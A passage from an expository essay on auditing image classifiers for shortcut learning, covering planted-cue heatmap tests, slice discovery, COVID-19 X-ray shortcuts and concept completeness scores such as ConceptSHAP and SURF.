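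Real methods scored high. On one set of simple rendered shapes, heatmaps scored between 0.987 and 1.00, depending on the cue. Concept-based explanations scored between 0.569 and 0.720 on the same images and between 0.707 and 0.744 on a second set. These results are evidence against a strong reading of the earlier study, in which explanations contain no trace of an unknown shortcut.

But the score does not measure whether an auditor could discover an unanticipated shortcut. The classifier outputs only whether a model relies on a shortcut, not which one. To train it, Cardozo and colleagues needed dozens of models that they knew relied on exactly the cue in question. An engineer who could produce those models would already have the tag on her list. A more relevant experiment would train the classifier on models that rely on squares and stripes and test it on models that rely on noise. If accuracy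 stayed high, the classifier could at least alert the engineer to a shortcut missing from her list, and she could then look for it.

### Tests in which the cue is in view

*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion. The researchers trained models to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and added one of three shortcuts (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction) to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images. They compared five methods that explain an already trained network with Attri-Net, a network whose predictions come directly from a map it produces for each disease.

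Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the cue's pixels that fall in the top 10% of the heatmap. If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are in the top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.75. Attri-Net and SHAP, which estimates the contribution of image patches, performed best. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but not on the bright lines, which only Attri-Net marked in a way a person could interpret. Gradient-based heatmaps did poorly. Guided Backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues had also tried, gave similar scores whether or not the model relied on the cue.

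Sun and colleagues conclude that the two best methods can reliably identify faulty behaviour. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because the formula counts pixels that the experimenters know belong to the tag and uses only images on which adding the cue flips the prediction. Both steps require knowing the cue. Their study had no human participants, and they say that experiments with people would be the ultimate test.

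Their setting is closer to the engineer's real situation than the unknown-cue measure of 2022, which allowed her only untagged films. Their test films carried the tag as often as the training films did, and her archive is full of tagged films. With a good heatmap of a tagged film, she needs no list and might notice a bright corner. A follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of enlarged hearts, and the picture summarising the features the model used for that disease clearly displayed the text. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that heatmaps have also exposed visually apparent shortcuts in medical models, but that experts must go through large sets of them by hand. The engineer therefore has a fair chance of finding small, visible marks if she looks at enough films with a good method, though she also has to recognise them as illegitimate.

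Several studies from 2025 and 2026 repeat the easier half of the original experiment, in which the evaluator knows the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch on pictures of dogs, added the same patch to pictures of ships, and checked whether its maps marked the patch. *DEXTER* (2025) had 100 online workers rate how well written reports reflected the presence or absence of a bias in a classifier, so the workers knew from the question that there might be one. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent as the auditor, instructs it to reveal the classifier's biases, and suggests categories of bias to consider. The agent must still form and test hypotheses, which is closer to real discovery than working through a list, but unlike the engineer, it is told from the start to look for bias.

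Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, planted a coloured square, a telltale background or a colour cast in small images of clothing and tried to train models not to use them. Methods that pushed the model's heatmap onto the object improved the agreement between the two by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on altered images, for example with everything but the object masked out, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. A heatmap that falls on the garment is therefore poor evidence that the model has stopped using the background.

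In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used a tool that groups similar heatmaps to expose a model's different strategies, so the auditor does not have to name a cue in advance. The tool performed poorly when the features were complex and when very few images broke the correlation between the cue and the label, which is when a hospital would most want it to work.

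### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

When researchers plant a shortcut, they know the right answer, which is hard to obtain for natural shortcuts. They can also control the shortcut's strength. *Hide and Seek* (2026) put a coloured block on 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the training images and trained a classifier at each rate. The gap between accuracy with and without the block widened as the rate rose. No archive of real radiographs offers that control. Planted cues also let researchers show that a method misses a shortcut known to be present or reports one known to be absent.

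The failures are more informative than the successes. The 2022 models that relied on the tag changed their answer more than 85% of the time when it appeared, and the tag was readable text. If the listed concepts' scores did not reveal that cue, they probably would not reveal a fainter one. A natural shortcut may be an exception if it is closely related to a listed concept, as beds are to bedclothes, because the scores may then provide some evidence of it.

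Successes on planted cues transfer less well to natural ones, which are usually less neat. The tag, the patch and the block each occupy a few known pixels. A scanner may affect the whole film, more like the blur or the colour cast, and the methods did worst on those cues. Adebayo and colleagues also excluded models with spurious scores between 0.1 and 0.85, although a model trained on ordinary hospital data could easily fall in that range by relying a little on several cues at once. Results can even fail to carry over between artificial tests. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods for correcting shortcuts on one benchmark performed poorly on others. The paper studied correction, not detection, but there is no obvious reason for detection to be more stable.

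A deeper limit is that experimenters can plant only shortcuts that somebody has thought of, because they must describe the cue well enough to write the code that adds it. The auditor doesn't know which cue was planted, but the sample still excludes every shortcut that nobody has imagined. This affects any attempt to estimate the detection rate for natural shortcuts from the share of planted ones found. The same limit applies to behaviours that researchers plant in language models.

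## Why does error analysis miss a shortcut that raises accuracy?

An auditor who cannot guess the right cue could start from the model's mistakes instead. In error analysis, she collects the inputs the model got wrong and looks for what they have in common. If most of the knees it got wrong contain metal implants, she has found a weakness without having to list implants beforehand.

Reviewing errors by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it with slice discovery methods. A slice is a group of inputs that share a property, such as films of patients with implants, and these methods look for slices on which the model does badly. Both approaches depend on errors, and a shortcut produces errors only on inputs where it points to the wrong answer.

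### How slice discovery works

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method that later work still builds on. First, a separate network trained on pictures and their captions converts each image into a list of numbers $z_i$, so that images with similar content get similar numbers. Then the method sorts the images into clusters, choosing the ones that make this quantity as large as possible:

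$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, \big[P(y_i \mid S_j)\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

Here $S_j$ is the $j$-th cluster, $y_i$ is the correct label of image $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction. The term with $z_i$ favours clusters of images that look alike. The terms in square brackets favour clusters whose images share a label and a prediction, such as a cluster of false alarms on healthy patients. A larger $\gamma$ gives these terms more weight. The method then compares each cluster with thousands of phrases and returns the best match as a description. The auditor computes the accuracy in each cluster and starts with the least accurate.

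Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a model, each with a known weak slice. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. But on natural images, when the weak slice came from a shortcut, Domino's clustering did worse than a much simpler procedure that only sorts images by correct label and prediction. That procedure puts all the false alarms in one group and all the missed cases in another.

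*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that detects enlarged hearts, using a simplified version of Domino that forms groups without the correct labels. This method divided 22,281 test X-rays into 15 groups, and accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across them. Grouping the same X-rays by recorded properties such as age, sex and camera view gave a range of only 80% to 94%.

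The second-weakest group contained many pacemakers. Retraining the network to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy on known pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%. The weakest group was less useful, because no recorded property explained why the network had called nearly every film in it positive. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise criticizes the approach in general because the groups it finds may mean little to a clinician.

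Other recent methods try to make the groups easier to interpret. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) clusters only the errors of a concept bottleneck model, according to the concepts behind each error. This gives clear explanations, but it needs complete concept labels, so it again depends on the list of concepts. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model propose possible failures, such as "bicycle at night", and keeps a proposal if errors are more common among images that fit it better.

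### Ten thousand test images

Suppose the engineer's network has learned to use only the hospital tag. It predicts disease if a film has the tag and no disease if it doesn't. She tests it on 10,000 films, half of them from patients with the disease. A conflict case is an input on which the shortcut points to one answer and the valid evidence to another. Here, that means a healthy patient's film with the tag or a diseased patient's film without it. The network gets every conflict case wrong and every other film right.

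| Conflict cases | Errors | Accuracy | Correlation between tag and disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| 500 | 500 | 95% | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 0 |

The last column assumes that half of the films have the tag, so that the conflict cases divide evenly between the two kinds. If $c$ is the share of conflict cases, the correlation is $1 - 2c$.

With no conflict cases, there is nothing for error analysis to examine. The network has a perfect score and knows nothing about knees.

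With 10 errors, the engineer has five tagged healthy films and five untagged diseased ones. She could spot the pattern if she laid them side by side, but she would probably take them for mistakes in the labels. If the hospital recorded the wrong diagnosis for even 1% of patients, the 10 would be scattered among about 100 other errors with no shared cause.

With 500 errors, slice discovery has a good chance of finding the shortcut. The false alarms are 250 healthy films that all have a tag, and the misses are 250 diseased films that all lack one. The simple procedure that beat Domino would separate these two groups exactly, which may partly explain why it did so well on shortcuts.

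Even an auditor who has recorded the tag will see a gap in accuracy between tagged and untagged films only if she also divides the films by diagnosis. The tagged films consist of 4,750 from diseased patients, which the network gets right, and 250 from healthy patients, which it gets wrong. Its accuracy on tagged films is therefore 95%, the same as on untagged films. Among healthy patients, however, the network is right on every untagged film and wrong on every tagged one.

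In the last row, the tag is unrelated to the disease, and the network does no better than a coin toss. Anyone would notice that something was wrong, even without slice discovery.

The four rows describe the same network, with the same reliance on the tag. How much evidence of that reliance appears in its errors depends entirely on how many conflict cases the test set contains. An in-distribution test set contains few or no conflict cases because it reproduces the correlation that made the shortcut useful during training.

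### Why the shortcut's own inputs look healthy

A network that reads only a tag is an extreme case. Suppose instead that a network combines the tag with some real signs of arthritis, and is right on 98% of films where the tag and the signs agree and 40% of conflict cases. A second network ignores the tag and is right on 92% of all films. With 500 conflict cases among 10,000 films, the first network scores 95.1% and the second 92%, so the engineer would choose the first. The first network remains more accurate until conflict cases make up about 10% of the test set.

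The same thing happened in the sound classifier experiment described earlier. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* compared a network trained on applause with laughter to one trained on applause without it. On test clips of applause with laughter, the first network scored 0.943 and the second 0.801. On clips without laughter, the second scored slightly higher, at 0.899 compared with 0.868, but that difference is within the margin of error.

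Slice discovery looks for groups that do worse than average. Zhang and colleagues write down the traditional definition, in which a group $S$ is an error slice if

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error} \mid S] - \mathbb{E}[\text{error}] > \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. Take the diseased patients with tags in the example with 500 conflict cases. The network's error rate on them is 2%, against 4.9% overall, so the difference is negative and no positive threshold can flag them. On a list sorted from weakest to strongest, the films on which the network leans on the tag successfully come last, and an auditor short of time won't get that far.

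The conflict cases would rank first if the method could isolate them, but that is hard when they are rare. With 10 of them in the test set, the network makes about 206 errors, and only six involve the tag. The other 200 might include real weak groups, such as blurred films, which would take up the auditor's attention.

Evaluations of slice discovery mostly avoid this difficulty. Eyuboglu and colleagues planted correlations between 0.2 and 0.8. If the cue and the label are each present half the time, at least 10% of the images are conflict cases. They also kept a trained model only if its accuracy on the planted slice was at least 10 points lower than elsewhere. These choices make sense for comparing methods, since a method cannot find a weakness that isn't there, but they mean that the 36% success rate applies to shortcuts that already visibly lower accuracy on part of the test set.

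Planting a correlation doesn't always lower a model's accuracy on the slice meant to be weak. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) found that, in the public version of Domino's benchmark, models were more accurate on several of the supposedly weak slices than they were overall, so it tested only on the worst slice in each setting.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on the hospital tag in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. They added a tag and bright vertical lines to chest X-rays. At the strongest setting, each mark appeared on 80% of the positive training films and 20% of the negative ones. They then treated the lines as known and the tag as hidden. Comparing films with and without lines missed the much larger gap that the tag caused, while slice discovery found it without information about either mark. This is good evidence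 that slice discovery can find an unnamed shortcut. But in the test set, each mark was equally common in positive and negative films, so half of the films were conflict cases for the tag, which is far from true of the engineer's archive.

Results are weaker where conflict cases are scarcer. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) trained networks to detect a collapsed lung on X-rays in which medical devices such as tubes were correlated with the absence of the condition. They fixed the affected group at 20% of each 300-image test set. When the method used images alone, an average of 57% of the ten images most typical of the best cluster belonged to the affected group, compared with 47% of all errors without clustering. Adding information from the image files raised the 57% to 64%. The words that distinguished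 the errors' medical reports included "tube" and "line", which would give an auditor a strong hint about the shortcut.

In the popular Waterbirds benchmark, a network has to distinguish land birds from water birds. The background usually matches the bird in the training data, but not in the official validation set, which researchers use to adjust their methods. Konforti and colleagues noticed that this validation set reveals the shortcut, so they replaced it with images drawn from the training data. For an ordinary network, an average of about half of the ten most typical images in Domino's best-matching clusters were then real conflict cases, in which the background does not match the bird.

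### Two cases from radiology

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 images gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones from a collection of 112,120 taken at one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the collections, such as the style of the letters that mark left and right, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

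This is the case in the first row of the table, at least for cues tied to a film's source. The networks did very well on new films from the same two collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on films from a hospital system in Spain. Analyzing errors on the first set could not have exposed the left-right markers, because every positive film in that set had the style of one collection and every negative film had the style of the other.

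To check the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative film. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative film and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive film. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they usually appeared in the positive films, also raised the odds. The researchers found these cues, which they had not guessed in advance, by looking at heatmaps and at films that a second network had altered to resemble the other class, and then tested them.

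The researchers also considered other reasons for the drop. Performance fell as much with simpler networks, so network size did not explain it. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some of those patients may have had nothing visible on their films. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only films on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

Even when the positive and negative films both came from one region, the Valencia area of Spain, the trained networks still did well on their own test films and poorly elsewhere. The negative films came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, over different periods.

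The second case involves collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed in 2020 that networks trained to detect the condition had learned to rely on the drain. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that such networks often fail on patients without drains, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. Many of those patients have not been treated yet, so they need a correct diagnosis most.

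Unlike the COVID-19 collections, an ordinary hospital archive contains conflict cases for the drain, because some patients have their X-ray before treatment. The network's errors on these patients are in the data, but the hospital's records may not show who had a drain. If most of the positive films show one, the network's overall score will still look good. To find the problem, an auditor has to think of drains and label them, or use a method that groups the patients without drains together.

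### Equal test scores, different networks

Test scores cannot help choose between networks that score equally well. D'Amour and colleagues described this problem in 2020 as underspecification. As with the pictures of stars and moons, several rules may fit the training and test data equally well. Two training runs that differ only in the random numbers used to start them can produce networks with equal test accuracy that behave differently under stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way.

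The sound experiment shows how large a hidden difference can be. One network learned to recognise liquid sounds from clips in which a woman was also speaking, and another from clips without speech. There was no real difference between their scores on test clips with speech (0.847 and 0.829), but on clips without speech the first scored 0.579 and the second 0.829. The networks had different training clips, so this is not strictly underspecification, but a developer who had only the test clips with speech would likewise be unable to see the difference from the scores.

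DeGrave's team tried to reproduce the published COVID-19 detectors, but the developers had mostly shared training instructions, not the trained networks. DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that randomness in training meant the same instructions could produce "a whole range of models". The team therefore trained and audited hundreds of networks.

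This matters to the engineer whenever the developer retrains her network. The new version may rely on the tag more than the old one did, even if its test accuracy and its error rate on every known slice are unchanged, so an audit of the old version does not cover the new one.

### Where to get conflict cases

The most common remedy is an external test set, drawn from another site, which can expose a shortcut that nobody has named. At the clinic that tags every film, for example, the network would misclassify healthy patients, giving the engineer the errors she needs. The test works only if the shortcut stops predicting the label at the new site. The network would pass again at a hospital that uses tags the way hers does.

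DeGrave and colleagues warn that a shortcut can keep working at a new hospital. Their networks relied on how patients were positioned, and positioning differed between positive and negative films in both of their datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex on films from new hospitals, so a detector could exploit a difference in infection rates between men and women if it existed at both sites. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, so even the reduced external score overstated how well the networks detected the disease. Stable performance at a new hospital is therefore only weak evidence that a network has no problem, though a drop is strong evidence that it has one.

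Better data collection can put conflict cases into the original data. Physics World reports that the team advises every hospital in a study to supply both positive and negative films. If each supplies them in the same proportion, no mark that only identifies the hospital can predict the diagnosis. The designers must name the hospital as a possible source of shortcuts, but they need not think of tags, marker styles or the position of the shoulders. This method doesn't affect cues that vary within a hospital, such as the chest drain.

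An auditor can also create conflict cases by editing or selecting inputs. *SpurBreast* (Won et al., 2025) selects breast MRI scans so that a chosen feature correlates with the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. A network that depends on the feature therefore does much worse on the test data. This approach gives the clearest result of these methods, but someone has to name the feature first.

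The same is true of tools that check for particular cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to detect one named difference between positive and negative films. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in one public COVID-19 collection but not in three collections that medical professionals had compiled. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, note that slice discovery can identify a vulnerable group without showing which cue causes the failures. Their own method maps where a shortcut acts in each image, but only for an attribute that the auditor has named and labelled.

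Another approach uses errors from early in training. Li and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut and the digit's shape was the valid evidence. The network picked up colour almost at once, and shape became dominant only later. During the early phase, such a network gets the conflict cases wrong. By the end of training it may have memorised them, so it no longer makes those errors on the training set. Some methods therefore stop a network early and give the training images it gets wrong more weight when training a second network. An auditor could look through the same images for a shared cause.

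This method doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, but it assumes that the network learns the shortcut before the valid evidence. Li and colleagues restrict their analysis to shortcuts that emerge early. A faint pattern left by one make of scanner might take longer to learn than a badly narrowed joint, and its conflict cases would not stand out among the early errors. Mislabelled and unusually difficult films also appear among those errors, so ten conflict cases would be as easy to overlook in a training set as in a test set. If the tag matches the disease on every training film, relying on it causes no early errors, and the auditor needs a method that does not start from errors.

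## How much of a model's behaviour do the listed concepts account for?

An auditor can also test her list as a whole. She discards everything the network has computed about a film except its scores on the listed concepts, then checks how well those scores alone predict the diagnosis. If they do much worse than the network, the list is missing something. She can learn this without identifying the missing cue or finding a wrong diagnosis.

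Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this check into a number, the completeness score.

### Computing the score

The calculation splits the network at one layer. The first part turns an image $x$ into activations, and the second part, $h$, turns the activations into a prediction. As in TCAV, the auditor has a direction in the activations for each concept. She then takes three steps:

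1. She measures how strongly the activations point in each concept's direction. Yeh and colleagues do this for each region of the image, set weak values to zero and rescale the rest. The results are the image's concept scores, $v(x)$.
2. She fits a map, $g$, that turns the concept scores back into a full set of activations. Yeh and colleagues used a small neural network with 500 hidden units.
3. She feeds the rebuilt activations into $h$, which she leaves unchanged, and measures how often the final prediction matches the correct label. She adjusts $g$ to make this accuracy as high as possible.

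The completeness score is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that she recovers:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{best accuracy from concept scores} - \text{chance}}{\text{model accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

Suppose half of the films show arthritis, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The network reaches 0.95, and the predictions rebuilt from the concept scores reach 0.905. The score is then 0.405 divided by 0.45, or 0.90. A list with no information about the label scores 0, and a list that matches the network's accuracy scores 1.

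The auditor could instead train a new classifier on the concept scores, but that would mostly measure how well the concepts predict the label in her data. Yeh and colleagues keep $h$ because the score then depends on the model under audit, and because fitting $g$ alone takes much less computing.

The score can pick up concepts that matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the other, then predicting the output from one feature is no better than chance, so either feature alone scores 0. The two together determine the output and score 1.

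TCAV would probably miss both features. A smooth version of the rule is $a + b - 2ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two features. Its slope in $a$ is $1 - 2b$, which is positive when $b$ is absent and negative when $b$ is present. Each case makes up half of the images with an output of 1, so the TCAV score is 0.5 and the concept fails the significance test.

### Dividing the score among the concepts

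To find out how much each concept contributes, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Their version, ConceptSHAP, adds the concepts to an empty list one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each concept the average amount by which it raises the completeness score:

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

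Here $C$ is the full list, $m$ is the number of concepts on it, and $\eta(S)$ is the completeness score of a shorter list $S$. In the exclusive-or example, each feature adds 0 to the score when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so each gets a share of 0.5. In theory, the shares add up to the score of the full list.

Yeh and colleagues applied this to a network that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. An algorithm found four concepts with a combined completeness score of 0.97, two made up mostly of negative phrases and two mostly of positive ones. The negative concepts received shares of 0.280 and 0.306, and the positive ones 0.174 and 0.141. The shares add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97, perhaps because Yeh and colleagues estimated them by regression.

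### What a low score shows

Suppose the auditor lists bone spurs and joint narrowing, and these concepts score 0.60. The network then gets 40% of its above-chance accuracy from something they do not capture. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends that users who get a low score label further concepts that might matter, but users cannot tell from the score which concepts are missing. The missing concept could be a hospital tag or a legitimate sign that the auditor forgot, such as calcification.

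*GCExplainer* (2021) gives a practical example of a low score, for networks that classify graphs or their nodes. The concepts it found scored 0.949 or higher on five of seven datasets, but only 0.678 on another, even though the network's accuracy there was 0.990. The paper attributes the low score to concepts describing the graph's base structure, which crowded out those needed for six of the classes.

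A low score is evidence that a concept is missing only if the fitting worked. The formula uses the best possible map, but the auditor has only the best one her training run found. A badly trained map or concept directions that are slightly off also lower the score. She should repeat the fit with other settings before looking for a missing concept.

### A high score for a concept the model ignores

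Take again a network that reads only the hospital tag, tested on films without conflict cases, so that its accuracy is 1.00. At the layer under audit, the network also encodes the shape of the joint, but its later layers ignore it. Shape alone predicts the diagnosis on 98% of films. If the auditor's list contains only shape, she gets

$$\frac{0.98 - 0.50}{1.00 - 0.50} = 0.96$$

The network does not rely on shape. The score is high because the fitted map turns a narrowed joint into the activations a tagged film normally produces, and the rest of the network then responds as it would to a tag. Yeh and colleagues usually aimed for a score above 0.95 when they tuned their method, and this list would meet that standard. An auditor who adds concepts until the score is high would stop here without having listed the tag.

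ConceptSHAP would mislead her even if she listed the tag. Shape alone has a completeness score of 0.96, the tag alone scores 1, and the two together score 1. Shape therefore adds 0.96 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.48. The tag gets 0.52. The chart would show two concepts of nearly equal importance, although the network uses only the tag. Shape gets a share because it contributes to the completeness score, even though it contributes nothing to the network's output. Shapley values guarantee a zero share only to a concept that adds nothing to the score being divided.

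A theorem in Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, makes the reason clear. They consider a single yes-or-no concept $c$ and a yes-or-no prediction $\hat{y}$, both coded as 1 or −1, and use the model's own predictions in place of the labels. The best accuracy from the concept is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \big|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{y} \mid c = \ell]\,\big| \cdot P(c = \ell)$$

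The formula depends only on how often the concept is present in the data and how often each prediction occurs with it, not on how the network arrives at its predictions. If shape and prediction agree on 98% of films of both kinds, the two averages are 0.96 and −0.96, and the formula gives 0.98.

Feng and colleagues describe the completeness score as a measure of whether a concept is sufficient for the prediction. Bassan and colleagues try to prove a much stronger kind of sufficiency, which requires that nothing outside the chosen set can change the prediction. Shape passes the weaker test on these films, but it would fail the stronger one because pasting a tag on a healthy knee would change the prediction.

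In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) found the same problem in concept bottleneck models with a side channel, an extra path through which information can bypass the named concepts. They examined a related completeness score that measures information instead of accuracy. In one of their examples, the final layer gives every concept a weight of zero and uses only the side channel. The score is still 1 if everything in the side channel can also be worked out from the concepts.

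This kind of overlap is normal for shortcuts, because valid signs also predict the label. The better the listed valid signs predict it, the more easily they can stand in for an unlisted shortcut.

### When the fitted map does the work

Suppose a layer has 100 activations and the auditor lists 100 directions chosen at random. The 100 scores almost certainly determine the activations exactly, so a map can recover them by solving 100 linear equations. If we ignore the information lost when weak values are set to zero, the list scores 1 even though none of its directions means anything. When a direction does have a meaning, the map can still use any unrelated information that leaks into its score.

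Yeh and colleagues knew that a high score does not make concepts meaningful. They proved that, under very strict assumptions, the directions that maximise a close variant of the score are the principal components, along which the activations vary most. People often can't interpret these. In a study with ten participants, the researchers showed images belonging to one concept and asked which of three others belonged with them. Participants were right 27% of the time for principal components, no better than guessing, and 73% of the time for concepts found by the researchers' own method, which favours directions with similar examples as well as a high score.

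In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025, published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026), Kumar and Ahuja argue that complicated maps have made many concept-based explanations look more faithful to the model than they are. To test the measures of faithfulness, they took a network that sorts images into 101 categories and built three explanations of its final layer. The first was perfect, since it consisted of the layer's own weights, split into directions and importances. The second kept the true directions but had random importances, and the third had random directions and random importances.

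They then rebuilt the network's predictions from each explanation in three ways. The first used a fitted two-layer map like that of Yeh and colleagues. The second, from an earlier method called ICE, rebuilt the activations without further fitting. The third was their own proposal, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). The table gives the share of images on which the rebuilt prediction matched the network's top class.

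| Explanation | Fitted map | ICE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% |
| True directions, random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Random directions and importances | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The fitted map, which has about a million adjustable parameters, did best on the explanation that contained only noise. It got the top class right, but its raw score for the correct class was off by about 180 times the true value on average. It also failed on the perfect explanation, which is a good reason to distrust a single low score.

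The exact percentages may not carry over to the original completeness score, because Kumar and Ahuja gave each class its own direction and processed the directions separately, whereas Yeh and colleagues feed all the concept scores into the map together. The percentages also depend on how the map is trained. When Kumar and Ahuja fitted it with a different measure of error, it matched the network on only about 6% of images for both the perfect explanation and the random one.

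A more flexible predictor does not always make much difference. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of finding concepts in an image network, with between 5 and 50 concepts. Fitting new predictors directly to the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9% compared with rebuilding the activations from the concepts and passing them through the network's remaining layers. An auditor can check her own case by refitting the predictor with the same number of random directions. If these score nearly as high as her concepts, most of the score comes from the fitted predictor rather than from her choice of concepts.

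SURF avoids the problem by having no fitted map. It multiplies each concept's score by the importance that the explanation gives it, and adds up the results to get a raw score for class $i$:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k}\, v_{i,k}(x)$$

Here $v_{i,k}(x)$ is the image's score on the $k$-th concept for that class, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the concept's importance. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a reader of the explanation has to do a similar sum mentally to get from the concepts to the prediction. If combining the concepts takes a neural network, the explanation tells the reader little about how the prediction follows from them.

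They also compare the outputs for all classes, not just the top one. One of their two error measures, which runs from 0 to 1, is half the total absolute difference between the real and rebuilt probabilities. If the network gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 and the sum gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3. With true directions and random importances, the top class was right on 97.5% of images, but this error was 0.862.

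Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven methods that find concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. Four of the methods matched the network's top class on at least 98.9% of images, yet their probability errors ranged from 0.195 to 0.628. Yeh and colleagues' method matched the top class on only 6.3% of images, though the comparison used only five of its 100 concepts for each class. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful to the model.

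SURF works only for a network's final layer and does not solve the problem of overlapping cues. If an explanation gave shape a suitable importance, the sum would still reproduce the tag-reading network's top class on 98% of films.

### A shortcut that acts on one film in a thousand

Suppose a network diagnoses almost every film from bone spurs and joint narrowing, but labels as severe any film with a certain scanner mark. One film in 1,000 has the mark. The listed concepts reproduce the network's diagnosis on the other 999. Even if the network is right on every marked film and the prediction rebuilt from the concepts is wrong on all of them, accuracy falls by only 0.001. For a network with accuracy 0.95, the completeness score drops from 1 to 0.998.

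Nobody would notice this drop, because an accuracy of 0.95 measured on 10,000 films has a standard error of about 0.002, which is twice as large. But the shortcut would determine every diagnosis at a clinic whose scanner leaves the mark on every film.

Kůr and colleagues use the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight than a plain average does because it squares each error before averaging. If the mark shifts the network's raw score by 5 on one film in 1,000 and the concepts miss this, the plain average error is 0.005 but the root-mean-square error is about 0.16. The auditor could also look at the individual films with the largest errors, but neither method helps if her test set contains no marked films.

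### Matching the labels or matching the model

Yeh and colleagues compare the rebuilt predictions with the correct labels, so a map gets no credit for reproducing the network's mistakes. The tag-reading network has an accuracy of 0.95 on 10,000 films, 500 of which are conflict cases. If shape predicts the diagnosis perfectly, the rebuilt predictions have an accuracy of 1.00, and the completeness score is 0.50 divided by 0.45, or 1.11. The score is above 1, as if shape explained more than all of the network's behaviour, because the rebuilt predictions are correct on the 500 films the network gets wrong.

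Feng and colleagues therefore replace the label with the model's own prediction. In their example of a model that decides on loans, finding out how an applicant's profession affects the decision doesn't require knowing whether the applicant later repaid. With this change, the rebuilt predictions match the network's on 95% of the films, and the network matches itself on 100%, so the score becomes 0.45 divided by 0.50, or 0.90. The 500 disagreements are the conflict cases that the auditor needs to see.

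Kůr and colleagues go further and compare the full outputs. Their model completeness error is the smallest root-mean-square difference between the model's output $f(x)$ and anything that a function $q$ could compute from the concept scores:

$$\inf_{q} \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - q(v(x))\|^2}$$

Since $q$ can be any function, this measures the information in the concept scores, regardless of which map the auditor fits. It better measures how much of the output the listed concepts can predict. It can't be used to tell whether a model relies on those concepts, because in an archive without conflict cases, shape can predict the tag-reading network's output almost as well as the tag can.

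### Turning the score into a test of reliance

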